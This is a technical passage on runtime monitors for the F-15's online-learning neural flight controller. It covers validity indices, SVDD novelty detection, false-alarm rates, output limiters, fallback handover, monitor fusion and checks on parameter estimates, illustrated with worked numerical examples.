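The formula handles sparse data well, because a small n widens the interval through both t and the square root. It less reliably detects inadequate learning, because a large n can offset a large error. For example, a third node with 6,400 samples and a typical error of 0.40, ten times that of node A, would have a half-width of 1.96 × 0.40/80, or 0.010, and the same score as node A.

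Whether that score is fair depends on where the errors come from. If they are random noise in the targets, they average out, and the node's output may be very accurate. If the node is trying to represent a steep slope with a single value, the errors are systematic and more samples will not reduce them. The interval for a single new target,

t·sⱼ√(1 + 1/nⱼ),

does not shrink to nothing as n grows. It gives ±0.08 for node A, ±0.65 for node B and ±0.78 for the third node. A developer who wants the index to reveal inadequate learning should use this version or show s next to the score. The possibility is a practical one, because Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, observed that the network had difficulty learning from data that were too uniform, changed abruptly or arrived at varying rates.

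No version of the formula can detect a wrong target. If the F-15's parameter-identification algorithm were always wrong by the same amount, the network would learn the wrong value, and the score would be high because the errors would be small. The rules that Darrah and colleagues extracted from a DCS trained on simulator data suggest how this could look. In all three nodes they print, the stabilator and pitch-rate values are exactly zero, with no spread. A local error statistic would give those outputs a perfect score whether zero was the right answer or the training data contained no estimate.

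Outdated targets have the same effect until new data arrive. Suppose damage shifts the true correction in node A's region by 0.30. As long as the aircraft stays away from that region, the node keeps its score of 0.83 even though its output is wrong by 30 times its half-width. If the aircraft returns and the node receives 16 samples, each with an error of 0.30, the pooled statistics give a score of 0.62, because the 64 earlier good samples outweigh the new ones. Using only the 16 new samples would give a score of 0.23. In either case the index responds to the damage, which the Bayesian error bar with a fixed noise variance cannot do. Once the network learns the new value, statistics based on fresh data also recover.

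The extracted rules offer a partial check on wrong targets. Each rule lists the range of inputs a node covers and the range of values it learned there, which an engineer can compare with the requirements. The first node in the pitching-moment example covers Mach 0.739 to 0.774, altitudes from 20,271 to 21,234 feet and angles of attack from 2.15 to 2.46 degrees. Darrah and colleagues give one case where this comparison would help. A designer could easily start the first two nodes at zero, and the network may then include regions outside the flight envelope, since neither Mach number nor altitude is zero in normal flight.

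### Why the index suits learning in batches

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* distinguishes two ways of training the network. The network can learn immediately from the new sample that each cycle of the control loop supplies, or it can learn from a group of samples collected in a buffer. The West Virginia researchers designed the validity index for buffered training. Mackall and colleagues confirm that the F-15 network was trained this way. A separate module assembled blocks of data from the incoming stream, and the network made several learning iterations on each block.

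Updating the network in batches makes its error statistics meaningful. Nodes move during learning, so a sample's nearest node can change, and errors recorded earlier describe an outdated network. After each batch, the program can go through the buffer again with the updated network, assign each sample to its nearest node and recalculate the errors. With 200 samples and the 22 nodes that the F-15 network grew on one set of flight data, this takes only 4,400 distance calculations. The resulting index is valid until the next update.

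The program must count each sample only once. If it gathered statistics over ten passes through the same buffer, node B would appear to have 40 samples instead of 4, and its score would rise from 0.15 to 0.49 without any new data. Correlation between successive frames inflates the count in a similar way.

When the network learned on every cycle, the same researchers used stability monitors instead. These calculate a Lyapunov function, which should keep falling as the learning settles, and they are sensitive to rapid changes in the network. The network does not change between batches, so such a monitor would have no changes to detect. Batch learning also delays the index. If a buffer takes ten seconds to fill and a control surface jams just after an update, the index will describe the undamaged aircraft for almost ten seconds.

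### How single parameters affect the output

An engineer cannot tell from a low score which part of the network is responsible. In *Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller*, Schumann and Liu defined two measures for the weights of a sigma-pi network, parameter sensitivity and parameter confidence. Both also apply to the DCS, where the parameters include the nodes' outputs and positions.

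The two-node example shows how the measures combine, although Schumann and Liu may scale them differently. The sensitivity of y to a node's output is that node's weight in the average, which is 0.5 for both nodes at an input of 0.5. Their half-widths, which can serve as the measure of confidence, are 0.010 for node A and 0.290 for node B. Multiplying sensitivity by half-width gives 0.005 and 0.145, so node B accounts for 97 percent of the uncertainty. The score would improve with a few more samples near node B but hardly at all with more flying near node A.

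Calculating the output's sensitivity to a node's position requires the derivative of the activation. If the outputs are 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, y is 0.15 at the midpoint and its derivative with respect to A's position is −0.14. Moving A towards the input by 0.1 therefore lowers y by about 0.014, which is more than node A's half-width of 0.010. The formula for C leaves out this effect because it treats the positions as exact.

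Links need separate attention because deleting one causes a jump that no derivative can describe. Suppose the input is just on A's side of the midpoint when the link between A and B becomes too weak and the program removes it. The average no longer includes B, so the output falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and the score rises from 0.25 to 0.83, although the network has gained no data. Mackall and colleagues identify this pruning as a particular concern for verification and recommend testing points near the edges of regions. Developers should log each deletion along with the index so they can trace a sudden improvement in the score to its cause.

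## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with support vector data description

An ordinary classifier is poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs because it needs examples of both healthy flight and failures, and engineers cannot collect examples of every failure. One-class methods need only normal examples, which engineers can record in any quantity. The West Virginia researchers chose a one-class method called support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin introduced in 1999 in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*.

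Liu and colleagues applied support vector data description to frames of seven numbers. Four were sensor readings, including Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. The other three were derivative errors, the corrections the DCS network had to learn. The detector therefore covered the network's training targets as well as its inputs.

### The smallest sphere around the normal data

In its simplest form, SVDD finds the centre a and radius R of the smallest sphere that contains every normal point xᵢ. It minimizes R² on the condition that |xᵢ − a|² ≤ R² for each point. To handle these conditions, the method gives each one a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 and combines them all in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

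L = R² − Σαᵢ(R² − |xᵢ − a|²).

Setting the derivatives with respect to R and a to zero gives Σαᵢ = 1 and a = Σαᵢxᵢ, so the centre is a weighted average of the data. Substituting these results back leaves

L = Σαᵢ(xᵢ·xᵢ) − ΣΣαᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ),

which the program maximizes over the αᵢ. Most of them come out as zero. The points with a positive αᵢ are the support objects, and they lie on the surface of the sphere. The program can discard all the others, because they affect neither the centre nor the radius. Chu, Tsang and Kwok, in *Scaling up Support Vector Data Description by Using Core-Sets*, note that this problem has no local minima. The program therefore reaches the same boundary wherever it starts, unlike the learning rule with two valleys.

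A sphere seldom fits flight data well. In level flight, for example, the angle of attack falls as speed rises, so normal points lie along a curve, and a sphere around the curve takes in a lot of empty space. But the formula uses the data only in inner products, xᵢ·xⱼ, and the program can replace each of these with a kernel K(xᵢ, xⱼ), which equals the inner product after a mapping into a space with more dimensions. A sphere in that space corresponds to a flexible boundary in the original one. Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, compared two kernels and got tighter boundaries from the Gaussian,

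K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²).

The width s sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. To test a new point z, the program computes its squared distance from the centre,

D²(z) = 1 − 2ΣαᵢK(z, xᵢ) + ΣΣαᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and accepts the point if this score is no greater than R², which is the score of a support object on the boundary.

### Two normal points and two kernel widths

Suppose the normal data consist of two points, −1 and +1. By symmetry, each has α = ½. With s = 2, the kernel between them is exp(−4/4) = 0.368, and the double sum is 0.684. Each point therefore scores 1 − 1.368 + 0.684 = 0.316, which is also the value of R². A new point at 0 has a kernel value of 0.779 with both, so it scores 1 − 1.558 + 0.684 = 0.126. This is below R², so the detector accepts it. A point at 1.5 scores 0.535, which is above R², so the detector classifies it as novel.

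With s = 0.5, the kernel between the two normal points is now practically zero, and R² is 0.5. The point at 0, midway between them, scores 1.46, which is above R², so the detector rejects it.

| Input | Score with s = 2 (limit 0.316) | Score with s = 0.5 (limit 0.500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126, normal | 1.463, novel |
| 0.9 | 0.281, normal | 0.539, novel |
| 1 | 0.316, on the boundary | 0.500, on the boundary |
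| 1.5 | 0.535, novel | 1.132, novel |
| 5 | 1.666, novel | 1.500, novel |

At the smaller width, the accepted region contains little more than the two data points. The midpoint is rejected once s falls below about 1.28. Whether it should be rejected depends on what the data represent. If −1 and +1 are two airspeeds, the midpoint should be accepted, because a healthy aircraft passes through every speed between them. But if they are the open and closed positions of a valve, a reading of 0 may mean that the valve has jammed. The data are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to use this knowledge to choose s.

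Adjusting the threshold does not make up for a badly chosen width. With s = 0.5, the designer would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 1.46 to accept the midpoint, and the detector would then accept everything out to ±1.91. With s = 2, raising the threshold from 0.316 to 0.40 only moves the edges from ±1 to ±1.21.

### Choosing the width and the threshold

Tax gives a way to choose s without any examples of failures. If the program leaves out a point that is not a support object and trains again, the boundary does not move and the detector still accepts that point. If it leaves out a support object, the boundary normally shrinks and the detector rejects the point. The share of support objects is therefore an estimate of the share of new normal points that the detector will reject. In the example above, both points are support objects, so the estimate is 100 percent. This is correct because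 a sphere trained on one point has zero radius and excludes the other.

Tax tested the estimate on 50 points from a banana-shaped distribution. At small widths, all 50 were support objects and the detector rejected all 250 fresh normal points. At large widths, about three were support objects and the detector rejected about 6 percent of the fresh points. Tax's procedure starts with the width s near the smallest distance between neighbouring points, then increases it until the share of support objects falls to the rejection rate the designer will accept.

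The estimate assumes that the training data are a representative sample, and flight data easily violate this. Liu and colleagues fitted their boundary to 800 frames from one 40-second simulated run. Consecutive frames, a twentieth of a second apart, are nearly identical, so leaving one out hardly moves the boundary and the estimate comes out too low. Forty seconds also cover very little of the flight envelope, so a healthy aircraft at another altitude could look novel. A developer should leave out whole flights rather than single frames.

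Even a low rejection rate produces many false alarms. At 20 frames a second, an hour of flight has 72,000 frames. If only two of the 800 training frames were support objects, the estimated rate would be 0.25 percent, or 180 healthy frames rejected an hour.

Liu and colleagues give the strict version of the method, which requires every training point to lie inside the sphere, so one corrupted frame in the recording would stretch the boundary. Tax's general version lets some points lie outside with a penalty, which it enforces by capping each αᵢ at a constant C. Since the αᵢ add up to 1, at most 1/C points can reach the cap and lie outside. To exclude up to eight of 800 frames, the designer would set C to ⅛, but this could also exclude rare but healthy manoeuvres.

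Tax also shows how to train with examples that the boundary must exclude. Liu and colleagues could have used simulated F-15 failures for this, but they trained only on healthy data. Training on known failures would refine the boundary only near those failures, so they are probably more useful as test cases.

Liu and colleagues say only that the threshold needs sufficient testing within each specific data domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the threshold of a related kernel method. The developer first chooses the share of normal points that the boundary may exclude. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 normal points withheld from training. A limit of one frame per flight hour requires about an hour of withheld flight, and much more in practice because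 successive frames are not exchangeable.

### Telling a transient from a failure

Liu and colleagues convert each frame's distance from the boundary into a "probability-like" novelty measure, for which they give no formula. One simple possibility is zero inside the boundary and

N = 1 − exp(−(D² − R²)/c)

outside it. With s = 2 and c = 0.2, an input of 1.5 has a novelty of 0.67 and an input of 5 has a novelty of 0.999. The conversion puts the scores on a convenient scale, but 0.67 does not mean a 67 percent chance of failure. The detector has no information about how often failures occur or what they look like. Suppose a control surface jams once in 100,000 flight hours and a healthy aircraft sets off one false alarm an hour. Then only about one alarm in 100,000 is genuine.

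The measure also levels off with distance. With s = 2, an input of 5 scores 1.67 and an input of 50 scores 1.68, so the detector can distinguish mild departures from large ones, but not large departures from each other. Distance also doesn't measure danger, because it depends on how the designer scaled the seven numbers.

Sensor noise and passing disturbances also produce novel frames, and the network should not learn from them. The West Virginia rule separates these transients from failures by the degree of novelty as well as its duration. Duration alone would be too slow because, as *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* explains, it may take time to see that a disturbance is transient, but extreme variability requires a response as quickly as possible.

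A cumulative sum, a standard tool in quality control, combines the two criteria, although the West Virginia rule may have worked differently. After each frame, the program updates a total,

T ← max(0, T + D² − R² − 0.05),

and raises an alarm when T reaches 1. With the two-point data and s = 2, an input that stays at 1.5 adds 0.169 per frame and sets off the alarm at the sixth frame, after 0.3 seconds. An input of 5 sets it off immediately. A disturbance that holds the input at 1.5 for three frames brings the total to 0.51, and it returns to zero within three frames once the input is back at 0. The price is that small, lasting changes escape. An input that settles at 1.05 is outside the boundary, but by less than the allowance of 0.05, so the total never grows.

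A designer might instead require five novel frames in a row. If 1 percent of healthy frames were novel, independently of each other, such a run would occur about once in 140,000 flight hours. But if each novel frame had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and 1 percent of frames were still novel overall, there would be about 59 such runs an hour. The designer needs to measure how long runs of novel frames last in healthy flight before choosing how many to require.

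A rule based on how long inputs stay novel cannot distinguish damage from a healthy condition missing from the training data. For example, a healthy aircraft that climbs above every altitude in the training data will look novel for as long as it stays there, just as a damaged one does. Only broader training data can prevent this kind of false alarm, but more data make training slower.

### Reducing the cost of training

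According to Chu and colleagues, the computation needed to train SVDD grows with the cube of the number of points. At 20 frames a second, ten minutes of flight contain 12,000 frames, 15 times the 800 that Liu and colleagues used, so training on them would take 3,375 times as much computation. Testing a frame takes much less, because it requires only one kernel value for each support object. With 100 support objects, that is 2,000 kernel values a second.

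In the 2005 dissertation, Liu reduced the computation needed for training with a strategy called "decompose and combine", and reported that this made the detector feasible in real time. The computation fell from O(n³) to what appears to be O(n^(3/2) log n). The university's online abstract has lost the exponent's formatting and prints it as "32", but 3/2 is the natural reading because n³² would be far larger than n³. For 800 points, n³ is 512 million and n^(3/2) log₂ n is about 218,000. The notation leaves out constant factors, so the actual reduction may have been quite different.

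For example, training on 20 groups of 40 frames takes 20 × 40³, or 1.28 million, units of work. If each group yields five support objects, a final round on those 100 points takes another million. The total is about 1/225 of the work needed to train on all 800 frames at once. The result is approximate because a frame discarded for being inside its own group's sphere can still be on the edge of the whole data set, and the final boundary may then be too small. The program can test the discarded frames against that boundary and add back any that fall outside.

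Chu and colleagues instead borrow core-sets from computational geometry, which are used there to approximate the smallest ball around a large set of points. The computation needed for training is still a problem in 2026. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) splits the data as far as possible, training a separate model on each point and combining the results. It addresses the one-class support vector machine, which Tax proves gives the same boundary as SVDD when both use a Gaussian kernel with matching settings.

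If the developer fits the boundary on the ground, training speed hardly matters in flight. It matters if the detector keeps training in the air, but then the detector is itself an online-learning component, with the same certification problem as the network it monitors. If it trained on frames recorded after a stabilator had jammed, it would also come to classify the damaged aircraft as normal, and the alarm would stop while the stabilator was still jammed. In the published test, Liu and colleagues fitted the boundary to healthy data before applying it to the failure data.

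### When novelty is the reason for having the network

Novelty alone does not justify switching off a network meant to handle unfamiliar conditions, but the network may not have been tested in those conditions, so novelty is no reason to trust it either.

The novelty measure also stays high while the network adapts. Suppose damage moves an input from 1 to 1.5 and keeps it there. With s = 2, the score stays at 0.535 even after the network learns to produce the correct output, because the detector compares the aircraft only with its healthy state. When novelty persists, a low validity index suggests that the network has not yet learned to handle the damage, and a rising index suggests that it is learning, though the index has its own blind spots.

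A developer can also fit two boundaries, one around healthy flight and the other around every condition in which the network has passed its tests, including simulated failures. An input outside the first boundary but inside the second indicates a kind of problem the network has handled before. An input outside both indicates a condition that the tests did not cover.

This arrangement helps only with conditions the developer has tested, and Jacklin points out that no finite list covers all possible damage. The kernel can also place untested conditions inside the boundary when they lie between tested ones. If the developer tested stabilator jams at −4 and +8 degrees and chose a large kernel width, a jam at +2 degrees would fall inside the second boundary even though nobody had tested it. The boundary in the two-point example accepts the midpoint for the same reason.

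### Failures that leave the inputs looking normal

A damaged aircraft can fly at an ordinary speed, altitude and angle of attack, in which case a detector that used only the sensor readings would find nothing unusual. The three derivative errors make the West Virginia detector more likely to detect the damage, because they reflect how the aircraft responds as well as its flight condition. If half an aileron is missing, the in-flight derivative estimates should move away from the wind-tunnel values even when the sensor readings stay within their usual ranges.

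However, these estimates depend on manoeuvres. A stabilator that jams at its trim position in smooth, level flight has no effect until the pilot or the controller tries to move it. Neither the detector nor any other monitor that uses only the same data can detect the jam before then. A surface position sensor would help once a command is sent, because it would show that the surface had not moved.

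The detector can also miss frozen signals, because it tests each frame separately and has no record of how the values should vary. In the two-point example with s = 2, a sensor stuck at 0 produces a constant score of 0.126, which is lower than the score of either training point and so counts as more normal.

*Detecting Novel Processes with CANDIES* (2016) addresses this type of problem with an online goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether recent data still follow the expected distribution. The test is for regions where normal data are already dense. According to the paper, new behaviour is harder to detect there, and most methods look only at sparse regions. If a healthy input were equally likely to be −1 or +1 in each frame, 20 consecutive frames at +1 would have a probability of about one in a million, but SVDD would accept every one of them. Real flight data are strongly correlated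 from frame to frame, so a designer would have to allow for long healthy stretches at nearly the same value.

### Recent work on monitors for aircraft

Current research calls inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution, and much of the aviation work on them concerns cameras that help an aircraft land. The networks in these systems normally stop learning before they enter service, so designers do not have to monitor a network that changes in flight. They still have to determine how well unfamiliar inputs predict wrong outputs.

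In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work by Guerin and colleagues to argue that an input's unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to whether a network will fail on it. A network can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. They therefore distinguish monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs from monitoring for inputs that are out of model scope, on which the particular network will not perform acceptably. The two kinds of monitor may use similar techniques, but a developer has to evaluate them differently. A scope monitor is good if it predicts the network's errors, regardless of how familiar the inputs are. SVDD is an out-of-distribution monitor, whereas the validity index and the Bayesian error bar come closer to monitoring scope.

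Dario and colleagues also separate both of these from the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. They illustrate the distinction with runway detection, but it fits the F-15 well. A jammed stabilator lies outside the healthy training data but inside the operational design domain, and a detector fitted only to healthy flight cannot distinguish it from a condition outside both.

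*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks for the internal features on which a network's answers normally depend, and discards the answer if they are absent. These features can be missing even when the image looks valid and the network gives a confident answer. To build the monitor, engineers must first establish which features the network uses. They can do this for a network that has finished learning, but in an online-learning network the relevant features might change during the flight.

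Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use data to define the operational design domain itself, and validate their method on synthetic benchmarks and an aviation case. Each normal point xᵢ has its own Gaussian kernel Kᵢ, and the affinity of a new point z is

1 − Π(1 − Kᵢ(z)),

where Π stands for the product over all the normal points. The affinity is close to 1 if z is near any normal point, whereas SVDD measures the distance from a common centre. With the two normal points at −1 and +1 and the kernel of width 2, the inputs 0 and 1.5 both have an affinity of about 0.95. SVDD accepts the first and rejects the second, but no affinity threshold could do that. The actual method sets the widths from the spacing of the data, and shrinks a kernel if it gives a known abnormal point too high an affinity.

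The construction is deterministic and does not depend on the order of the data, which makes it easier for a reviewer to reproduce. Christensen and colleagues exclude neural out-of-distribution detectors from their study because a learned detector would need its own training and assurance and, in a safety-by-design process, its own operational design domain.

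## Turning an estimate into an alarm or an action

A low validity index or a wide error bar has no effect on the aircraft until a designer connects it to a response. Responses range in severity from turning on a cockpit light to switching the network off. Any of them can do harm if the estimate is wrong, so the choice depends on how often that will happen.

### What a low reading can trigger

**Warning the pilot** does not affect the controls, so a false warning only distracts the pilot. In the West Virginia University master's thesis *Information fusion schemes for real time risk assessment in adaptive control systems*, Mladenovski (2004) proposes a signal like a traffic light with five settings, from green for a highly trusted output to red for an untrusted one.

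The F-15 team worried most about a hardover, in which the network suddenly drives a control surface a long way and holds it there. A warning light is too slow for this fault. In one test that Larson and colleagues describe, an automatic monitor, which reacts faster than a pilot watching a light, disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum still carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

**Stopping the learning** protects a well-trained network from bad data, and Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the Confidence Tool's output to decide when to stop and restart learning. But after damage, confidence is lowest just when learning is most needed. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, confidence in the network's output fell drastically after a stabilator jammed, while the network was adapting intensely. Their monitors settled within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, because the network kept learning,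 so a rule that stopped learning at low confidence would have prevented the recovery.

Such a rule can also keep learning paused indefinitely. In the one-weight example, learning halves the error from 0.80 to 0.40 in ten samples. If a monitor froze the weight at the first large residual, the error would stay at 0.80, the residuals would stay large and nothing would restart the learning. A designer could limit each pause to a fixed time, but Jacklin and colleagues note that learning may have to produce results within a few seconds, so even a short pause takes up time that learning needs. Another option for the first F-15 controller is a second copy of the network that keeps learning without affecting the controls and takes over once it predicts new data better than the frozen one.

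**Keeping suspect data out of the network** is a narrower measure. Liu and colleagues propose using the novelty detector to filter out such data. This works for a passing disturbance, which the rule on the degree and duration of novelty should identify. But after a stabilator jams, every frame is novel, and a filter that blocked them all would leave the network trained for an undamaged aircraft. Data from a damaged aircraft can be unfamiliar but accurate, so it is better to filter by data quality, as the F-15 team tried to do.

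**Blocking the network's output** leaves the first F-15 controller with its wind-tunnel derivatives, and the second with dynamic inversion and ordinary feedback. The DCS in the first controller can safely keep learning while its output is blocked, because its training data come from parameter identification. The second controller adjusts its weights using the tracking error. If the network's output no longer affects that error, the weights keep growing until the term with L limits them, and the network may apply far too large a correction when its output is restored. Blocking the output also disturbs a damaged aircraft that depends on the correction.

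The F-15 team therefore limited the second network's output before cutting it off. Its "floating limiter" placed a moving window around each command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the surfaces could move. The window followed the command slowly, so a command that kept moving in one direction reached its edge. The limiter then held the command to the window's speed, signalled the network to stop learning and started a timer. After 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw, it disconnected the network. In the pitch hardover that had reached 10.5 g, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

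**Handing over to a fallback controller** is the most drastic response and the easiest to analyse, because engineers know which control law will fly the aircraft afterwards. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) considers run-time assurance, an architecture of this general kind, for neural controllers that are difficult or impossible to certify under US military criteria. Both F-15 controllers could hand over in this way. In the first, according to Williams, a safety monitor combined groups of derivatives into checksums and compared them with stored values. Either one large error or a smaller, persistent error triggered the handover. This monitor and the floating limiter both compared the system's numbers with limits that engineers had chosen, and neither used a trust estimate.

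The handover must not endanger the aircraft either. The project's pilot allowed it to change the acceleration by no more than 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically. A greater difficulty is that the fallback may cope badly with the damage. In some simulations with scripted stick movements, the floating limiter disconnected the network within a few frames after it was engaged. This happened mostly with the largest stabilator and canard failures, where the network had the most to correct. The team avoided the problem by replaying stick movements recorded from human pilots, who compensated for the reduced stability.

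The limiter also needed different settings before, during and after a failure. In roll, its window could drift 430 times as fast in the three seconds after a four-degree stabilator failure as before it. The team could prepare these settings because it chose the failures. With real damage, something would first have to identify the failure, and the second controller was designed to avoid the need for that step.

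### How often the alarm sounds

At 20 frames a second, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per frame raises 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds on average. Even when a 95 percent error bar is perfectly calibrated, the true value falls outside it in 5 percent of frames, or 3,600 frames an hour.

Monitoring several outputs increases the number of false alarms. The first F-15 controller estimated 13 derivatives in flight. If each had its own monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and the false alarms were independent, at least one monitor would give a false alarm in 12 percent of frames, or about 8,800 frames an hour.

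As with the novelty detector, a designer can require several bad frames in a row. Requiring ten delays the response by half a second. If frames were independent and 1 percent were bad, the probability of ten bad frames in a row would be 10⁻²⁰, but correlation again makes long runs far more common. Suppose that 1 percent of healthy frames are still bad overall, but each bad frame has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. The 720 bad frames then arrive in about 72 bursts an hour, many of them long.

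| Bad frames required in a row | Delay | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 72 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 28 |
| 42 | 2.1 s | 1 |
| 108 | 5.4 s | 0.001 |

Reducing false alarms to one an hour requires a 2.1-second delay, which is most of the time the network in Liu and colleagues' simulation needed to recover unaided. Even ten frames would be too many for a hardover, because the floating limiter's 0.10 seconds in pitch is only two frames at this rate.

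Raising the threshold avoids the delay but can miss real damage. With independent Gaussian errors, limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a threshold of 4.35 standard deviations instead of 1.96. In the one-weight example, this raises the threshold from ±0.41 to ±0.91, which is more than the 0.80 error that the damage causes. Noise would still push some measurements past the threshold, but roughly four times in ten the network would learn the new weight before that happened, and no alarm would sound.

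Each response can have its own threshold. A data filter that wrongly rejects 1 percent of frames loses only 1 percent of the network's training data, but a handover with the same false-alarm rate would disconnect the network within seconds of every engagement.

### Combining several monitors into one measure

Mladenovski wanted to replace several readings with a single measure of confidence in the DCS network. The thesis uses four monitors, which measure each training sample's distance from the nearest node, the second-nearest node, the nodes linked to the nearest one and the nodes not linked to it. The program divides each distance by the largest value that monitor has produced so far and treats the result, a number between 0 and 1, as a degree of belief that the network's output is unreliable.

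The first method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a framework for combining degrees of belief from different sources. If two monitors give readings a and b, the combined belief that the output is unreliable is

m = (ab)ⁿ / [(ab)ⁿ + ((1 − a)(1 − b))ⁿ],

and the confidence is 1 − m. With n = 1, this is Dempster's rule, which assumes independent sources. Robin Murphy, who worked on mobile robots, introduced the exponent for sources that are not independent, with a smaller n for a stronger correlation. Mladenovski chose Murphy's rule because all four monitors observe the same network, and set n to 0.5 for lack of a good understanding of how strongly they depend on each other.

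Suppose two monitors read a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. Then ab is 0.48 and (1 − a)(1 − b) is 0.08. Dempster's rule gives m = 0.48/0.56 = 0.86, so the confidence is 0.14. Murphy's rule takes the square root of both products and gives m = 0.693/(0.693 + 0.283) = 0.71, so the confidence is 0.29.

To include more monitors, the program combines the first two, then combines the result with the third, and so on. With n = 0.5, this amounts to a weighted average of the readings' log-odds, log(a/(1 − a)). The last of four monitors has a weight of one half, the third a quarter and the first two an eighth each, so the order affects the answer. Mladenovski calculates the lowest and highest confidence that any order can give, and proves that sorting the readings in increasing order gives the lowest and decreasing order the highest.

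| Four readings | Confidence, Dempster's rule | Confidence, Murphy's rule (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.80 to 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.30 to 0.67 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.20 to 0.20 |

Dempster's rule treats four matching readings as much stronger evidence than one, while Murphy's rule with n = 0.5 gives them no extra weight. Mladenovski also treats a wide gap between the highest and lowest confidence as a warning. But this gap measures disagreement, so it disappears when all four monitors indicate serious trouble. A designer should therefore base the alarm on the lowest confidence and use the gap only as additional information.

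The second method uses fuzzy logic, which allows a reading to belong partly to two categories. Mladenovski sorts each reading into good, normal and bad, so a reading of 0.25 might count as half good and half normal. Four monitors with three categories each require 3⁴ = 81 rules, each assigning one combination a confidence level from very low to very high. The program applies every rule to the degree that the readings fit it, overlays the results and takes the centre of the combined area as the confidence. An engineer can read the rules and give one monitor more influence than another, but the rules depend on the designer's judgement, and using five categories would increase their number to 625.

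Both methods divide by the largest value so far, so a severe first failure can mask a second one. If a failure produces a distance of 0.05 when the previous maximum was 0.10, the reading is 0.5. If an earlier failure in the same flight had produced a distance of 0.50, the same event would give a reading of only 0.1.

Combining the monitors cannot reveal a fault that none of them can detect. All four compare the network with its training data, so, like the validity index, they miss a wrong target. If the network learns a wrong target accurately and all four readings are 0.05, Murphy's rule gives a confidence of 0.95 and Dempster's rule gives 0.99999.

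More monitors of the same kind would not help. If each of four monitors missed one failure in ten, independently of the others, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But if one failure in a hundred were undetectable by all monitors of that kind, they would miss at least that share, however many the designer added. Jacklin and colleagues repeat Heimdahl's warning that nobody knows how much more confidence to place in several tools than in one. A monitor that uses different data, such as the measured position of a control surface, would help more than another distance measure.

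### The F-15's automatic checks on parameter estimates

*Real-Time Stability and Control Derivative Extraction From F-15 Flight Data* (Smith, Moes and Morelli, 2003) describes the four validity tests that determined which parameter estimates the DCS in the first controller should learn.

The first test compares an estimate's standard error with a fixed limit. The second does the same with the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the size of the estimate. In simulations, these two tests could fail to separate good estimates from bad when control inputs were small or absent, so a third test checks whether the aircraft's response contains enough power to be informative.

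The fourth test is a counter that runs from 0 to 5. It rises by one when an estimate passes both the relative-error and information tests, and falls by three when the estimate fails either. The estimate is valid if the counter is at 3 or more and the standard error is within its limit. From 0, it takes three passes in a row to reach 3. From 5, one failure lowers the counter to 2, but the next pass returns it to 3, so that estimate can be valid.

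Three passes in a row are weaker evidence than three independent passes would be, because the algorithm used a ten-second window and two estimates made one second apart shared nine tenths of their data. The relative-error test also becomes stricter as the true value approaches zero, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. On this aircraft, the change in pitching moment with angle of attack reverses sign near Mach 1, so the test would tend to reject even accurate estimates there.

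The team set the limits using simulated manoeuvres with added noise, then ran recorded flight data through the algorithm after landing. In one sequence at Mach 0.9, in which the pilot repeatedly moved the controls one way and then the other, four of the 13 derivatives never passed the tests. The limits were probably too strict for two of them, one that matched the aerodynamic model well and one that gave repeatable results. For one of the yawing-moment derivatives, a wide range of values passed. Some rejections were sensible. For example, the second of three pitch manoeuvres gave a value that disagreed with the other two, and it was rejected because its relative error was about 20 percent, against a limit of 10 percent.

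Smith and colleagues concluded that the system was "marginally successful" overall, though they called it "moderately successful" in their abstract. Tech Briefs repeated the first verdict in 2006 and added that the tests would need refinement before use in an intelligent flight control system. Neither account includes a rate of wrong decisions. The team would have needed the true derivatives to calculate one, and it had only an aerodynamic model that it expected to contain errors.

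If the tests reject a good estimate, the controller keeps its existing value for longer. Williams reports that in one automated manoeuvre during the 2003 flights, the DCS left a pitching-moment derivative at its wind-tunnel value for about four seconds, until the first estimate passed. If the tests accept a bad estimate, the DCS stores it and can recall it whenever the aircraft returns to a similar flight condition, even long after the faulty data have left the ten-second window.

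## How the estimates behaved when failures were injected

NASA Ames and West Virginia University described six injected failures in enough detail to compare. Five took place in simulators, and the origin of the sixth is uncertain.

| Tool | Injected failure | Source of the aircraft data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Tool, 2004 | Control surface stuck at one angle | Simulink model of the F-15 |
| Confidence Tool, 2004 | Control surface stuck at another angle, close to the limit of stability | Simulink model of the F-15 |
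| Confidence Tool, 2005 | Canard failure | F-15 simulator at Dryden |
| Confidence Tool, 2006 | Left stabilator failure of 2 degrees | Uncertain |
| SVDD and stability monitors | Left stabilator locked at +3 degrees | West Virginia simulator |
| SVDD and stability monitors | Half of the right aileron missing | West Virginia simulator |

### The Confidence Tool with stuck surfaces and a failed canard

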